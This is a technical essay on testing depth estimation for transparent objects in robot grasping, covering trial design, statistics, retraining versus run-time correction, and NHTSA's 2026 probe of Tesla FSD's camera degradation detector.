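Scores for masks and depth maps measure parts of a pipeline, while a robot trial tests whether the whole system completes a task, such as placing a glass upright in the right place. The scores don't always predict the outcome of a trial, because a gripper touches an object in only a few places, and depth errors there matter far more than the average error.

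### Why depth error does not settle the outcome

Suppose two depth maps of a drinking glass both have a mean absolute error of 1 cm. In the first, every pixel is 1 cm too far. In the second, 90% of the pixels are exact and the other 10%, in a patch where the wall behind the glass shows through, are 10 cm too far. With the first map, the gripper reaches 1 cm too deep, but its fingers still close around the glass. With the second, the patch looks like open space, and the robot may push a finger into the glass. The same error is harmless if the patch is near the foot, where no finger goes. The second map has the higher root mean square error (3.2 cm against 1 cm) wherever the patch lies.

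Different depth scores can also rank the same methods differently. Bai and colleagues trained several stereo networks on the same rendered images of transparent objects. Selective-IGEV had a lower mean disparity error than their own network, ClearDepth (1.27 pixels against 2.14), but ClearDepth had a smaller share of pixels with errors above 1 pixel (16.3% against 17.6%). They didn't include Selective-IGEV in their robot trial, so the trial can't show which score better predicts grasping success.

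The grasp planner, the software that chooses where to place the fingers, has a large effect of its own. Hu and colleagues tested this on opaque objects, where depth is reliable. They compared the grasps ranked highest by GraspNet, a general-purpose planner, with those ranked highest after re-scoring all the candidates to favour well-aligned, centred grasps. Re-scoring reduced the average angular error of the chosen grasp from 22.5 to 3.8 degrees and its distance from the object's centre from 35 to 8.5 mm. Success rose from 94% to 98%. The paper reports this rise as statistically significant but doesn't give the number of attempts. If the attempts were independent, significance would require roughly 185 per method. When a trial introduces a new corrector and a new planner together, their effects can't be separated.

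### Designing the comparison

The cleanest design uses one planner and changes only the depth map it receives. The robot attempts each arrangement of objects twice, once with corrected depth and once without, in random order. Between attempts, the experimenters put the objects back by matching the live camera picture to a saved one. Here is an invented result for 100 arrangements:

| | Success with correction | Failure with correction |
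|---|---|---|
| Success without correction | 70 | 5 |
| Failure without correction | 17 | 8 |

Correction raises the success rate from 75% to 87%. The evidence for this comes from the 22 arrangements where the outcomes differ, of which 17 succeed only with correction and 5 succeed only without it. If correction made no difference, each of the 22 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur in fewer than 2% of such trials. The table includes the five arrangements that failed only with correction, which two separate success rates would not show.

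A learned planner complicates the comparison. Training a separate planner on each kind of depth map, as in the ClearGrasp trials, lets each planner adapt to the faults in its input, but then the planners differ as well as the depth maps. Using the same planner for both isolates the effect of the depth maps but favours the kind it was trained on. Running the test both ways would show how much this choice affects the results.

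It helps to add a third condition in which a person draws the masks. If success rises sharply with hand-drawn masks, as accuracy did in the Booster experiment, the detector is limiting the system's performance.

The test objects should be new to every network in the pipeline, which requires holding back whole objects from training, not just some photographs of them. Backgrounds and lighting should vary too. ClearGrasp's photographers avoided the sharp caustics that cause errors in its detector, so a trial under the same soft light would not reveal those errors.

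Ordinary objects belong in the trial because false alarms on them can only do harm. Suppose correction raises success on glass from 60% to 90% but lowers it on ordinary objects from 95% to 92%. A trial with glass alone would show a gain of 30 percentage points. In a warehouse where 5% of the objects are glass, the overall success rate would fall by 1.35 points. Correction would raise the overall rate only if glass made up more than about 9% of the objects.

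Experimenters also have to decide beforehand what counts as an attempt. If a robot skips 20 of 100 glasses and picks up 76 of the other 80, it succeeds on 95% of its attempts but only 76% of the glasses. Both figures are useful, but the first alone makes a robot that skips objects look better than it is.

### Tracing each failure to its cause

When an attempt fails, experimenters can use the recorded images to work out which part was at fault. They also need the true shape of the scene, which they can measure using a spray-painted copy of the glass, as in ClearGrasp's benchmark. They can then take the following steps.

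1. Check the planned grasp against the true shape. If it would have fitted, the fault lies in the gripper or the arm.
2. If it would not have fitted, draw the mask by hand and run the corrector and planner again. If the new grasp fits, the detector was at fault.
3. If it still doesn't fit, give the planner the true depth. If that produces a good grasp, blame the corrector.
4. If even true depth leads to a bad grasp, the planner was at fault.

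A grasp can fail when the mask is bad and the corrector is weak, even though either problem alone would have ruined it. Someone following the steps above would then blame only the corrector, so the log should also record how much of the glass the mask covered.

The purpose of testing the whole system is to find out which improvement is worth making. For example, a pipeline might have a detector that works on 97% of attempts, a corrector that works on 96%, and a planner and gripper that together work on 92%. If a success needs all three and their failures are independent, the overall success rate is 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.92, or 86%. A perfect detector would raise that to only 88%, whereas a perfect planner and gripper would raise it to 93%.

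### TransGraspNet and ClearDepth on real robots

Hu and colleagues built TransGraspNet for laboratory glassware. It has a detector and a learned corrector, followed by the re-scored planner. A robot arm with a depth camera on its wrist had to find an object, lift it 30 cm, hold it for three seconds without slipping, move it 20 cm sideways and set it down upright. The arm completed the sequence in 48 of 50 attempts in simple scenes and 43 of 50 in hard ones, where objects were crowded together.

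This is a demanding test, since a robot can lift a glass and still knock it over while putting it down. But the researchers did not run the same robot on glass with uncorrected depth, so the trial measures the reliability of the whole system, not how much the correction contributed. The paper also reports only totals, without saying which of the four requirements each failed attempt did not meet, though that breakdown would have covered only nine failures.

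In a separate test, the robot carried a small flask and a bottle, both half full of coloured liquid, over 30 cm at up to 0.5 m/s and spilled nothing. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, and even ten runs without a spill would be compatible with a spill rate as high as 26%.

The revised version of ClearDepth reports a larger trial with a better comparison. Bai and colleagues used three sources of depth with the same grasp planner and a two-finger gripper: the standard stereo depth of a ZED 2 camera, the depth-completion network published with the TransCG dataset, and ClearDepth. They made 150 attempts in each setting, apparently with each method.

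| Depth source | Mixed objects, single | Mixed objects, cluttered | All transparent, single | All transparent, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZED 2 camera | 78% | 63% | 62% | 58% |
| TransCG network | 80% | 70% | 78% | 67% |
| ClearDepth | 98% | 92% | 98% | 90% |

On transparent objects in clutter, ClearDepth beat the TransCG network by 23 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 32, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The camera's own depth was good enough for 58% of the grasps in that setting. A trial needs this uncorrected baseline because, without it, a reader might credit the new method with the whole 90% success rate. The mixed scenes also contained opaque objects, but results for these are not listed separately, so the average could hide a small loss on ordinary objects.

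Bai and colleagues also looked into why grasps failed. Inaccurate depth was the main cause. Sometimes the depth map left out the transparent part of an object and the gripper ran into it. In other cases, stray points inside the transparent region led the planner to a bad grasp. Poor grasp choices caused other collisions and drops. Depth errors made up a much smaller share of failures for ClearDepth than for the other methods.

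ClearDepth is a stereo network trained for transparent objects and uses no mask, so these results test retraining the base model rather than a detect-and-correct pipeline. Its 90% can't be compared directly with TransGraspNet's 86% in cluttered scenes, because the ClearDepth trials scored only the grasp, while the TransGraspNet trials also required the robot to carry the object and put it down safely. A version of the ClearDepth system with a multi-fingered hand succeeded in 86.2% of grasps, but that experiment didn't compare it with another method.

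### How many attempts are enough

With only 50 attempts, a success rate is a rough estimate. A 95% interval for the true rate p can include every value for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard deviations of p. For 43 successes in 50 attempts, its ends are the solutions of

|0.86 − p| = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 50),

which are 0.74 and 0.93. The true success rate in the hard scenes could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 93%. For 48 of 50, the same formula (known as the Wilson interval) gives 87% to 99%. The two intervals overlap. If the simple and hard scenes were in fact equally difficult, a gap at least this wide would still appear in about one such pair of trials in six.

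Whether 50 attempts are enough depends on the size of the effect. A trial needs only about 26 attempts with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 58% to 90%. For a rise from 86% to 90%, it needs more than 1,000 with each. The same is true of the drop from 95% to 92% on ordinary objects in the earlier example, so a typical grasp trial would probably not detect it.

Rare failures need the largest trials of all. If a robot fails with probability q on each attempt, the chance that it gets through n attempts without failing is (1 − q)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that q is below 1 in 1,000, the trial has to be long enough that a robot with exactly that failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

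0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

That is about 3,000 attempts without a failure, or 50 hours at one attempt per minute. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,740 attempts. n attempts without a failure show that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n, so 50 such attempts show only that it is below about 6%.

Even after 3,000 successful grasps in a trial, a robot that makes 1,000 grasps a day could still fail about once a day. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the robot's future work. Three thousand grasps of the same tumbler under the same lamp would be weak evidence of how well the robot can grasp a wine glass by a window. The trial could include many objects and positions, with extra attempts on the cases that both the base model and the detector are most likely to get wrong. Those extra attempts need to be reported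 separately so that they don't distort the estimate for ordinary use.

### A visibility detector in millions of cars

Vehicles on the road encounter far more conditions than any laboratory trial can cover. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver-assistance software that perceives the road through cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to detect when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver. The known failure inputs are sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The system relies on the driver as the fallback and has no equivalent of the corrector that rebuilds the depth of a glass.

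The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), a Reuters report published by Malay Mail, explains that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the analysis, states that the investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators had reviewed, the detector either failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD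 had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

Reports differ on the injuries. Malay Mail reports two injury crashes besides the fatal one, while Electrek (2026) reports one death and one injury. NHTSA's table lists two "injury incidents" but only one injured person and one death. The fatal crash is probably one of the two incidents, which would make Electrek's count correct.

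Tesla's position is known mainly through NHTSA, and the company did not immediately respond to Reuters in March. Its own analysis found that an updated detector might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This does not mean the update would have prevented those three, and by the same analysis it would have made no difference to the other six. Tesla began work on the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. When NHTSA closed the first stage of the case, it noted that it did not yet know when the update had reached drivers or which cars had it. Tesla has also said publicly that "direct photon-counting", a newer way of reading the camera sensors, eliminates the degradation from glare.

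### The numbers that NHTSA asked for

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 requests. In several of them, NHTSA asks for the figures needed to evaluate a detector. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September.

| What NHTSA asked for | What it would help to establish | Due |
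|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, misses, false alarms and correct rejections for two detector versions | Recall and false-alarm rate on Tesla's test data | 12 August |
| Time from the first sign of poor visibility to detection, alert and disengagement | How much warning the driver gets | 12 August |
| Miles driven each month in each driving mode | How much use lies behind the crashes | 12 August |
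| Alerts before each crash, and the time from the last one to the impact | Whether each failure was a miss or a late warning | 23 September |
| Changes made to reduce false alarms and needless braking, and any trade-offs | Whether fewer false alarms came at the cost of more misses | 23 September |

Tesla's answers do not appear to be public. Even when they are, the counts in the first row will need careful interpretation, because recall on a test set depends on how much fog, glare and dust it contains and how severe they are. NHTSA also asked how many examples of each condition the data include.

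Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of cameras alone. Radar would be a natural cross-check because sun glare does not affect it, but the title alone does not show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

The investigation was still under way in the autumn. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more fatal crashes in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, based on federal filings whose redactions limit what the public can learn. Neither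 report is evidence of a visibility failure, because establishing one would require knowing what was visible to the cameras and whether the detector responded.

### Why nine crashes do not give a miss rate

The nine crashes show that misses and late warnings happen in ordinary service, in conditions that Tesla had already built a detector to catch. They can't show how often, because computing recall requires counting the correct detections as well as the misses. A crash investigation finds some of the misses but almost none of the correct detections, since a driver who gets a timely warning and takes over has nothing to report.

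The number of misses is also uncertain, but it is likely to be well above nine. Most misses probably end without a crash, because the road ahead is clear or the driver reacts anyway. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Dividing nine by 3.2 million vehicles would not give a reliable miss rate, because it ignores how often each car met glare or fog with FSD switched on.

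An operator with access to its own logs could estimate the miss rate by checking a random sample of uneventful driving. Suppose a fleet records a million short clips and the detector marks 10,000 of them. Reviewers check 500 of the marked clips and find that 80% show impaired cameras, which implies about 8,000 correct detections. They also check 3,000 of the 990,000 unmarked clips and find three misses. That suggests about 990 misses in all, for a recall of 8,000 / 8,990, or 89%. Because this estimate is based on only three misses, the 95% interval for the total runs from about 200 to 2,900, and recall could be anywhere from 73% to 98%. To narrow that range, the reviewers would need to check many more unmarked clips or concentrate on drives into low sun and through fog. The same method works for a warehouse robot that meets glass only occasionally.

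### A driver is a different kind of fallback

When the base model can't be trusted, a geometric corrector supplies the missing depth and the robot carries on. If the fallback is a human driver, the driver has to notice the warning, look at the road, work out what is wrong and take control of the car.

A driver needs time to react and brake, so a detection is useful only if it comes early enough. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 m before braking. With a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needs another 64 m to stop. An alert for a stationary obstacle must therefore come at least 109 m, or 3.6 seconds, ahead. An ordinary benchmark would count an alert one second before impact as a correct detection, even though the driver would have no time to brake. Tests of such a detector should therefore report recall at a stated warning time.

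A needless correction to a bare wall changes a few depth values and does not affect the next image, but a needless alert can lead a driver to ignore the next one. This gives designers a reason to make alerts rarer or milder, which can weaken the real ones. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made these changes and what testing it did on drivers' ability to respond.

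Unlike the corrector, which never runs when the glass detector misses a pane, a driver who is watching the road can see the glare and take over without any alert. Tesla requires drivers to pay constant attention, but people tend to become less watchful when automation works well most of the time. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene. The agency's letter lists public statements that could encourage this misunderstanding, including a post by Elon Musk that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In 2025, NHTSA had already raised concerns about messages implying that the system could operate safely without continuous monitoring.

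The two fallbacks also need different tests. Engineers can test a geometric corrector on thousands of recorded images, and it will give the same answer each time it is run on the same image. A driver's response varies with fatigue, distraction and trust in the system, so testing it requires trials with ordinary drivers who don't know when the cameras will fail.

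## Correcting at run time or retraining the model

A detect-and-correct pipeline compensates for the base model's errors in estimating the depth of glass. If engineers can fix those errors by retraining the model, the robot needs neither a detector nor a corrector. Whether retraining is worth attempting depends on how badly current models still fail on glass.

### How current models score on glass

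The usual benchmark is Booster, a dataset of shiny and transparent scenes by Zama Ramirez and colleagues. It contains 606 stereo pairs of 85 indoor scenes, photographed at 12 megapixels under varying light. The team measured true depth by painting the difficult surfaces and projecting patterns onto them. They also outlined the materials by hand, so glass and mirrors can be scored separately, and they keep the true depth of the test images secret. Older benchmarks such as KITTI, a collection of street scenes, have no material labels, and the best stereo networks have error rates near 1% on them.

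Booster is the basis of a series of public competitions. *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on HR Depth from Images of Specular and Transparent Surfaces* (Zama Ramirez, Tosi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four finalists in stereo and four in single-image depth. In the stereo table, a pixel is bad if its disparity is off by more than 2 pixels, and mean errors are in pixels. CREStereo is the organisers' baseline.

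| Stereo entry | Bad pixels, glass and mirrors | Mean error, glass and mirrors | Bad pixels, other surfaces | Mean error, other surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRC-B | 42.5% | 4.7 | 22.5% | 1.8 |
| Robot01-vRobotit | 45.2% | 5.1 | 28.8% | 2.5 |
| NJUST-KMG | 50.3% | 5.8 | 18.8% | 1.8 |
| weouibaguette | 52.3% | 18.5 | 13.6% | 1.3 |
| CREStereo | 59.6% | 24.7 | at least 13.9% | 3.0 |

The limit of 2 pixels is strict, because the images are 4,112 pixels wide. It corresponds to about a third of a pixel in an image 640 pixels wide. Even so, every entry does far worse on glass and mirrors than elsewhere. The entry with the fewest bad pixels over whole images, weouibaguette, has the most of the four finalists on glass and mirrors, so a buyer who looks only at the overall score could pick the wrong network. (The organisers credit CREStereo with 8.3% bad pixels on other surfaces and call it the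 best there. That figure can't be right, since 13.9% of the same pixels are off by more than 4 pixels.)

Single-image networks did better. The winner, Lavreniuk, put 87.7% of glass and mirror pixels within a ratio of 1.05 of the true depth, compared with 82.1% of other pixels. For the baseline, ZoeDepth, the figures were 45.2% and 60.2%. These scores overstate the networks' accuracy because the organisers fitted a scale and a shift to the true depth of each image before scoring. In the example images, the entries handle the glass of an oven but still do poorly on mirrors and water.

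There is less evidence on how newer models handle glass. In *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained their own versions of FoundationStereo and tested them on Booster. After 5 of 15 passes through the training data, the standard design had a mean error of 1.00 pixel, and a version that started from their own pretrained network had a mean error of 0.86. These results are weak evidence of how FoundationStereo handles glass, because both figures cover whole images and neither version had the full training of the released model.

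Wang and colleagues tested two recent single-image depth models on ClearGrasp's real photographs, measuring error separately for transparent objects and for everything else. Depth Anything V3 had a mean absolute error of 20 mm on transparent objects and 18 mm elsewhere, while MoGe-2 had 53 mm on transparent objects and 11 mm elsewhere. The amount of error to correct therefore depends heavily on the robot's base model.

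### Training on rendered and touched glass

The most direct way to retrain is to add more images of glass with correct depth labels. Rendering is the cheapest way to produce them, and ClearDepth, the stereo network from the robot trials in the previous section, learned from rendered images.

A test by Liu and colleagues shows both the benefit and the drawback. They rendered about 13,000 stereo pairs of rooms, tabletops and windows, in which a glass object stands among five to eight opaque ones, sometimes with stains on the glass. They trained one copy of RAFT-Stereo on these images and another on Scene Flow, a general collection of rendered scenes, then tested both on real images from Booster at a quarter of the full resolution. A pixel counts as bad if its disparity is off by more than 3 pixels.

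| Training images | Mean error, transparent | Bad pixels, transparent | Mean error, other | Bad pixels, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene Flow | 7.98 | 35.9% | 1.11 | 4.3% |
| Rendered glass | 5.10 | 26.4% | 1.26 | 7.4% |

Retraining on rendered glass cut the mean error on transparent surfaces by 36%, but more than a quarter of the pixels there were still bad, and ordinary surfaces got worse. By the same kind of break-even calculation as for a detector's false alarms, the retrained network has a lower mean error than the original wherever transparent surfaces cover more than about 5% of the image, but fewer bad pixels only where they cover more than about 24%. Retraining does not always make ordinary surfaces worse (training on the merged labels of Costanzino and colleagues improved them too), but an engineer has to test for it.

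Rendered glass never looks exactly like the glass on a particular robot's table, so Bian and colleagues get labels by touch. A robot arm presses a tactile sensor against a real object, and the contact gives the true depth of a small patch. Earlier methods needed an accurate 3D model of every object, which takes a lot of manual work. Each touch takes 20 to 30 seconds, so the system has to choose carefully where to touch.

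1. The stereo network assigns a probability to each candidate disparity at a pixel and predicts their average. The software adds up the probability that lies close to this prediction and calls the sum the confidence.
2. It marks the pixels with low confidence and blurs the result, so that thin object edges count for less than broad uncertain areas. The strongest point becomes the first one to touch.
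3. Before touching anything, it trains a copy of the network to be more certain at that point. Similar pixels become more certain as well, so the next choice falls somewhere different.
4. When the list is complete, the arm touches every point and the measured depths fine-tune the original network. An extra term in the training loss keeps the network from forgetting what it knew about untouched surfaces.

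Fine-tuning on a hundred touches reduced the error on transparent objects from 17.5 to 15.5 mm, including on ones the arm had not touched. The touching takes 33 to 50 minutes and the fine-tuning another 10 to 20. An 11% improvement is reasonable for about an hour of unattended work, though most of the error remains.

Choosing points by confidence also misses errors the network is confident about. In the worked example, the drinking glass has a disparity of 70 pixels and the wall behind it 58.3. If the network gives each a probability of one half, it predicts the average, 64.2 pixels. No probability lies near that value, so the confidence is close to zero and the arm touches the glass. If the network puts all its probability on the wall, its confidence is 1 and the arm never touches the glass, even though the depth is 10 cm wrong. Adding some points from a glass detector's mask would let the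 arm find such errors.

### Learning from the holes in sensor depth

Depth cameras return no reading on many transparent, shiny or textureless surfaces. In January 2026, Tan and colleagues released LingBot-Depth, a network trained to fill in these missing readings.

LingBot-Depth adapts masked training, in which a network learns by reconstructing hidden parts of its input. It divides the colour image and the depth map into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. The network always receives the whole colour image, but training hides between 60% and 90% of the depth patches. Patches with no readings are always hidden, and patches with some readings missing usually are. If these are too few to reach the target share, training also hides complete patches at random. The network fills in the hidden depth from the colour image and the remaining depth patches. Real holes are harder to fill than random ones because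 they cluster on difficult materials.

This training needs correct depths for the hidden patches. For about a million simulated samples, the renderer supplies these depths, and an ordinary stereo program run on rendered image pairs imitates the faulty camera. For two million real captures, another stereo network computes the depths from the camera's two infrared images, and a left-right check removes inconsistent pixels. Pixels on a clear pane in front of a wall can still pass this check, and their labels then wrongly give the depth of the wall instead of the pane.

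The masking also deals only with missing depth, so a false reading from behind the glass can stay in the input. The simulated samples may teach the network to correct such readings, because they pair stereo depth that contains errors with error-free labels. The main accuracy tests don't measure whether it does, because they use artificial holes and noise in ordinary scenes. On the most heavily damaged NYUv2 images, LingBot-Depth had a root mean square error of 0.18 m, compared with 0.31 m for PriorDA.

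A grasping trial with a multi-fingered hand is closer to the question. The robot tried each object 20 times with each kind of depth.

| Object | Successes with LingBot-Depth | Successes with raw depth |
|---|---|---|
| Steel cup | 17 | 13 |
| Transparent cup | 16 | 12 |
| Toy car | 16 | 9 |
| Transparent storage box | 10 | not graspable |

For the transparent cup, a gap this large would appear about 30% of the time even if the two depth maps were equally good. Over the first three objects combined, the robot succeeded 49 times with refined depth and 34 times with raw depth, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The robot could not grasp the storage box at all with raw depth, and it still failed half the time with refined depth.

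LingBot-Depth resembles a learned corrector because it runs after the camera, but it needs no glass mask and processes the whole depth map. For the engineer, it amounts to a new base model. Training it took about seven and a half days on 128 GPUs, which few robot builders could repeat, but they can download the trained network.

### Predicting more than one depth

A pixel on a window can correspond to two surfaces, and more labels do not determine which surface's depth the model should predict. Liu and colleagues avoid this choice with a network that predicts a disparity for each surface.

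The two-depth network had no clear advantage on Booster's transparent surfaces. Its mean error there was 5.33 pixels, worse than three of the five single-depth networks trained on the same rendered glass, the best of which, MoCha-Stereo, had 3.87. On other surfaces, the two-depth network had the lowest error of all, 1.04 pixels. Liu and colleagues point out that Booster consists mostly of small objects, while their method is meant for windows and doors. In their own rendered scenes, its average depth error was 0.014 m, compared with about 0.19 m for the others, but that score includes the background behind the glass, for which a single-depth network has no output.

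The network also estimates whether each pixel has one surface or two, much as a glass detector would. The researchers say this estimate works "like a semantic map", and it still has visible flaws. A model that predicts several depths per pixel can therefore miss glass, just as a separate detector can.

*SeeGroup* allows more layers and works from a single image. For each pixel, it predicts up to four peaks along the line of sight. Peak i has a centre dᵢ and a width bᵢ, and its height at depth x is

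Lᵢ(x) = exp(−|x − dᵢ| / bᵢ) / (2bᵢ).

The network takes the highest peak at each depth, Λ(x) = max Lᵢ(x), and training minimises

−Σ log Λ(d),

summed over the true depths d at that pixel. For the drinking glass in front of the wall, the sum has one term for 0.50 m and one for 0.60 m. It comes out the same whichever peak covers which surface, so the network can keep a whole bottle in one layer even where another object overlaps it. If both peaks sit on the wall and have a width of 1 cm, the term for the glass rises by 0.10 / 0.01 = 10. Leaving out the glass is therefore costly. A second term penalises peaks that match no real surface.

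The test used 1,500 real photographs in which annotators had ordered marked points by depth. SeeGroup ordered groups of four points correctly 70.1% of the time, up from 61.3% for the best earlier method. When all four points lay on the first surface, it was right 72.7% of the time. These figures measure only depth order, so an engineer can't use them to judge whether a gripper will reach the glass. Common faults were extra layers, such as a bottle's back wall split in two, and errors in unfamiliar scenes.

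A robot that needs only the nearest surface may not benefit from SeeGroup's design. On the validation images, a simpler network with a separate output for each layer ordered groups of first-surface points correctly 78.4% of the time, compared with 73.6% for SeeGroup's. The simpler network did much worse than SeeGroup's on the deepest layer.

### Repainting the glass and keeping the model

SeeClear, the repainting system from March 2026, leaves the single-image depth model as it is and changes only the photograph it receives.

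The repainting uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps. Wang and colleagues trained it on pairs of rendered images that differ only in the object's material, which is glass in one and a matt solid in the other. The model therefore learns to add shading that fits the object's shape. The dataset, SeeClear-396k, holds 66,000 pairs, made from 11 objects in 10 rooms by changing the viewpoint, lighting and proportions. The "396k" is the total number of files, including depth maps and masks. At run time, the software cuts out a square around each object, repaints it in ten steps and puts it back.

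The table compares SeeClear with its two base models and with four networks developed for transparent objects or other difficult conditions. Depth4ToM is the network that Costanzino and colleagues retrained. D4RD was built for difficult conditions in general, MODEST estimates depth and masks together, and DKT adapts a video-generating model. All scores come from ClearGrasp's real images.

| Method | Mean error, transparent (mm) | Within a ratio of 1.05, transparent | Mean error, other surfaces (mm) | Trained on this dataset |
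|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V3 | 20.0 | 75.8% | 18.0 | No |
| Depth Anything V3 + SeeClear | 17.9 | 78.1% | 16.9 | No |
| MoGe-2 | 53.0 | 17.8% | 11.2 | No |
| MoGe-2 + SeeClear | 22.9 | 71.4% | 10.7 | No |
| Depth4ToM | 20.9 | 70.5% | 30.1 | No |
| D4RD | 36.2 | 42.7% | 15.5 | No |
| MODEST | 33.1 | 54.0% | 59.1 | No |
| DKT | 18.6 | 81.3% | 72.0 | Yes |

SeeClear removed more than half of MoGe-2's error on transparent objects but only a tenth of Depth Anything V3's. Switching from MoGe-2 to Depth Anything V3 would have reduced the error on transparent objects slightly more than adding SeeClear did, but would have left a larger error everywhere else. The small gains on ordinary surfaces are weak evidence of improvement there, because the evaluation fitted outputs that lacked a fixed scale to the true depth, and more accurate depth on glass changes that fit.

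DKT was trained on both of the main test datasets, so its scores on them are hard to compare with those of other methods. On ClearGrasp, it predicted depth within a factor of 1.05 of the true value for more glass pixels than any other method, but its mean error on other surfaces was 72 mm because it placed the background too far away. On TransPhy3D, a set of rendered scenes, its mean error over whole images was 13.9 mm, compared with 16.8 mm for SeeClear with MoGe-2.

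For a fairer comparison, the researchers tested both methods on TDoF20, a set of real images of 20 transparent objects that neither method was trained on. SeeClear with Depth Anything V3 had a mean error of 36.0 mm on the objects, compared with 45.6 mm for DKT. The published comparison has no score for Depth Anything V3 alone, so SeeClear's advantage could come from the newer depth model rather than the repainting.

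A more informative experiment, also missing, would be to fine-tune Depth Anything V3 directly on SeeClear's rendered pairs, which come with true depth. Comparing that network with the unmodified one plus SeeClear would show whether the data are more useful for retraining or for repainting. Wang and colleagues compared SeeClear only with networks that also differ in design and training data.

The mask matters less than it did for flat paint. In the earlier tests, using a box or a point instead of a mask still gave a smaller gain, although either can lead the diffusion model to alter pixels next to the glass or leave part of it clear. All of those tests gave the system each object's rough location, so they don't cover cases where the detector marks an ordinary object by mistake.

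The repainting can also fail when the mask is good. In crowded scenes, the squares around neighbouring objects overlap, and a later square can restore the transparent look of an object already painted in an earlier one. Blending the pieces by mask prevents this. Without blending, repainting produced only a sixth of its usual gain. The diffusion model also receives a summary of the kind of object it is painting. When the researchers took this summary from a different image network, parts of the glass stayed clear and the gain almost vanished. SeeClear treats every photograph separately, so the painted shape can change from one video frame to the next. The team lists consistency across frames as future work, along with translucent materials and objects with several transparent layers.

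### What each approach leaves the engineer with

A retrained model is simpler to run because it takes the same time on every image and has no detector threshold to set. Costanzino and colleagues showed in an experiment that it can also tolerate flawed masks in training that would ruin a correction at run time. Retraining is usually the better choice for a failure that appears in almost every image. Dai and colleagues studied shelves with elastic bands and found that retraining worked far better than painting the bands out.

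The retraining has to be repeated, though, because each new version of the base model starts without it. Depth Anything went from its first version to its third in about two years. The labelled images can be reused, so later rounds take less work than the first, but someone still has to run the training and check the results on ordinary surfaces again. Retraining is impossible if the depth comes from a camera with closed software.

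SeeClear worked with two base models without changing either. An engineer can inspect the mask and the painted photograph, see which is wrong, and switch the step off if it does harm. With a retrained network, the engineer can inspect only the depth map. To find the cause of a wrong depth, they have to search the training data, and the repair may cause other errors.

The errors that remain after retraining are also harder to notice. In one TDoF20 image, DKT left a transparent object out of the depth map, and nothing in the output marks such places as doubtful. A pipeline marks the glass it detects, so a robot can slow down or check there, but the pipeline gives no warning about glass its detector misses.

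A robot can keep these warnings without the corrector by running a glass detector alongside the retrained depth model. The detector no longer affects which depth the robot uses, so a loose mask causes extra checks instead of wrong depth. However, the robot still has a detector to run and maintain, which removes part of the reason for retraining.

### A warehouse arm

Suppose an arm makes 1,000 picks a day. With its present depth camera, it succeeds on 60% of glass objects and 95% of ordinary ones. The engineers have two options, with invented figures for each:

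- Run-time correction raises success on glass to 85%. The detector falsely marks 2% of ordinary objects, and success on those falls by 10 percentage points.
- Retraining raises success on glass to 90%, but lowers success on all ordinary objects from 95% to 94%.

| Extra successful picks per day | Glass 5% of objects | Glass 20% of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time correction | 10.6 | 48.4 |
| Retraining | 5.5 | 52.0 |

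When glass makes up 5% of the objects, retraining gains 15 picks on glass and loses 9.5 on ordinary objects. Correction loses 1.9 on ordinary objects, because it isn't applied to most of them. The two options break even when glass makes up about 14% of the objects. If the engineers can retrain without losing picks on ordinary objects, retraining is better at any share of glass, so retraining's loss on ordinary objects is the first figure to measure.

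A robot arm that handles little glass should start with run-time correction. Its scene stands still, so a few seconds of extra processing are acceptable, and it can move its camera or ask for help when the result looks wrong. Stored 3D models suit a few known bottles, while varied glassware requires ClearGrasp's approach or SeeClear. SeeClear's output needs a scale, which the arm can get by aligning that output with the camera's depth readings of the table.

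In the meantime, the arm can collect labels for retraining by touching glass objects in quiet periods and storing the measured depths, including at points that the detector marked but the depth model gave high confidence. The labels will then be ready if the share of glass rises or the model keeps failing on the same objects. The retrained model should replace the corrector only after it has done better on objects that were neither touched nor in the training images, and no worse on the ordinary stock.

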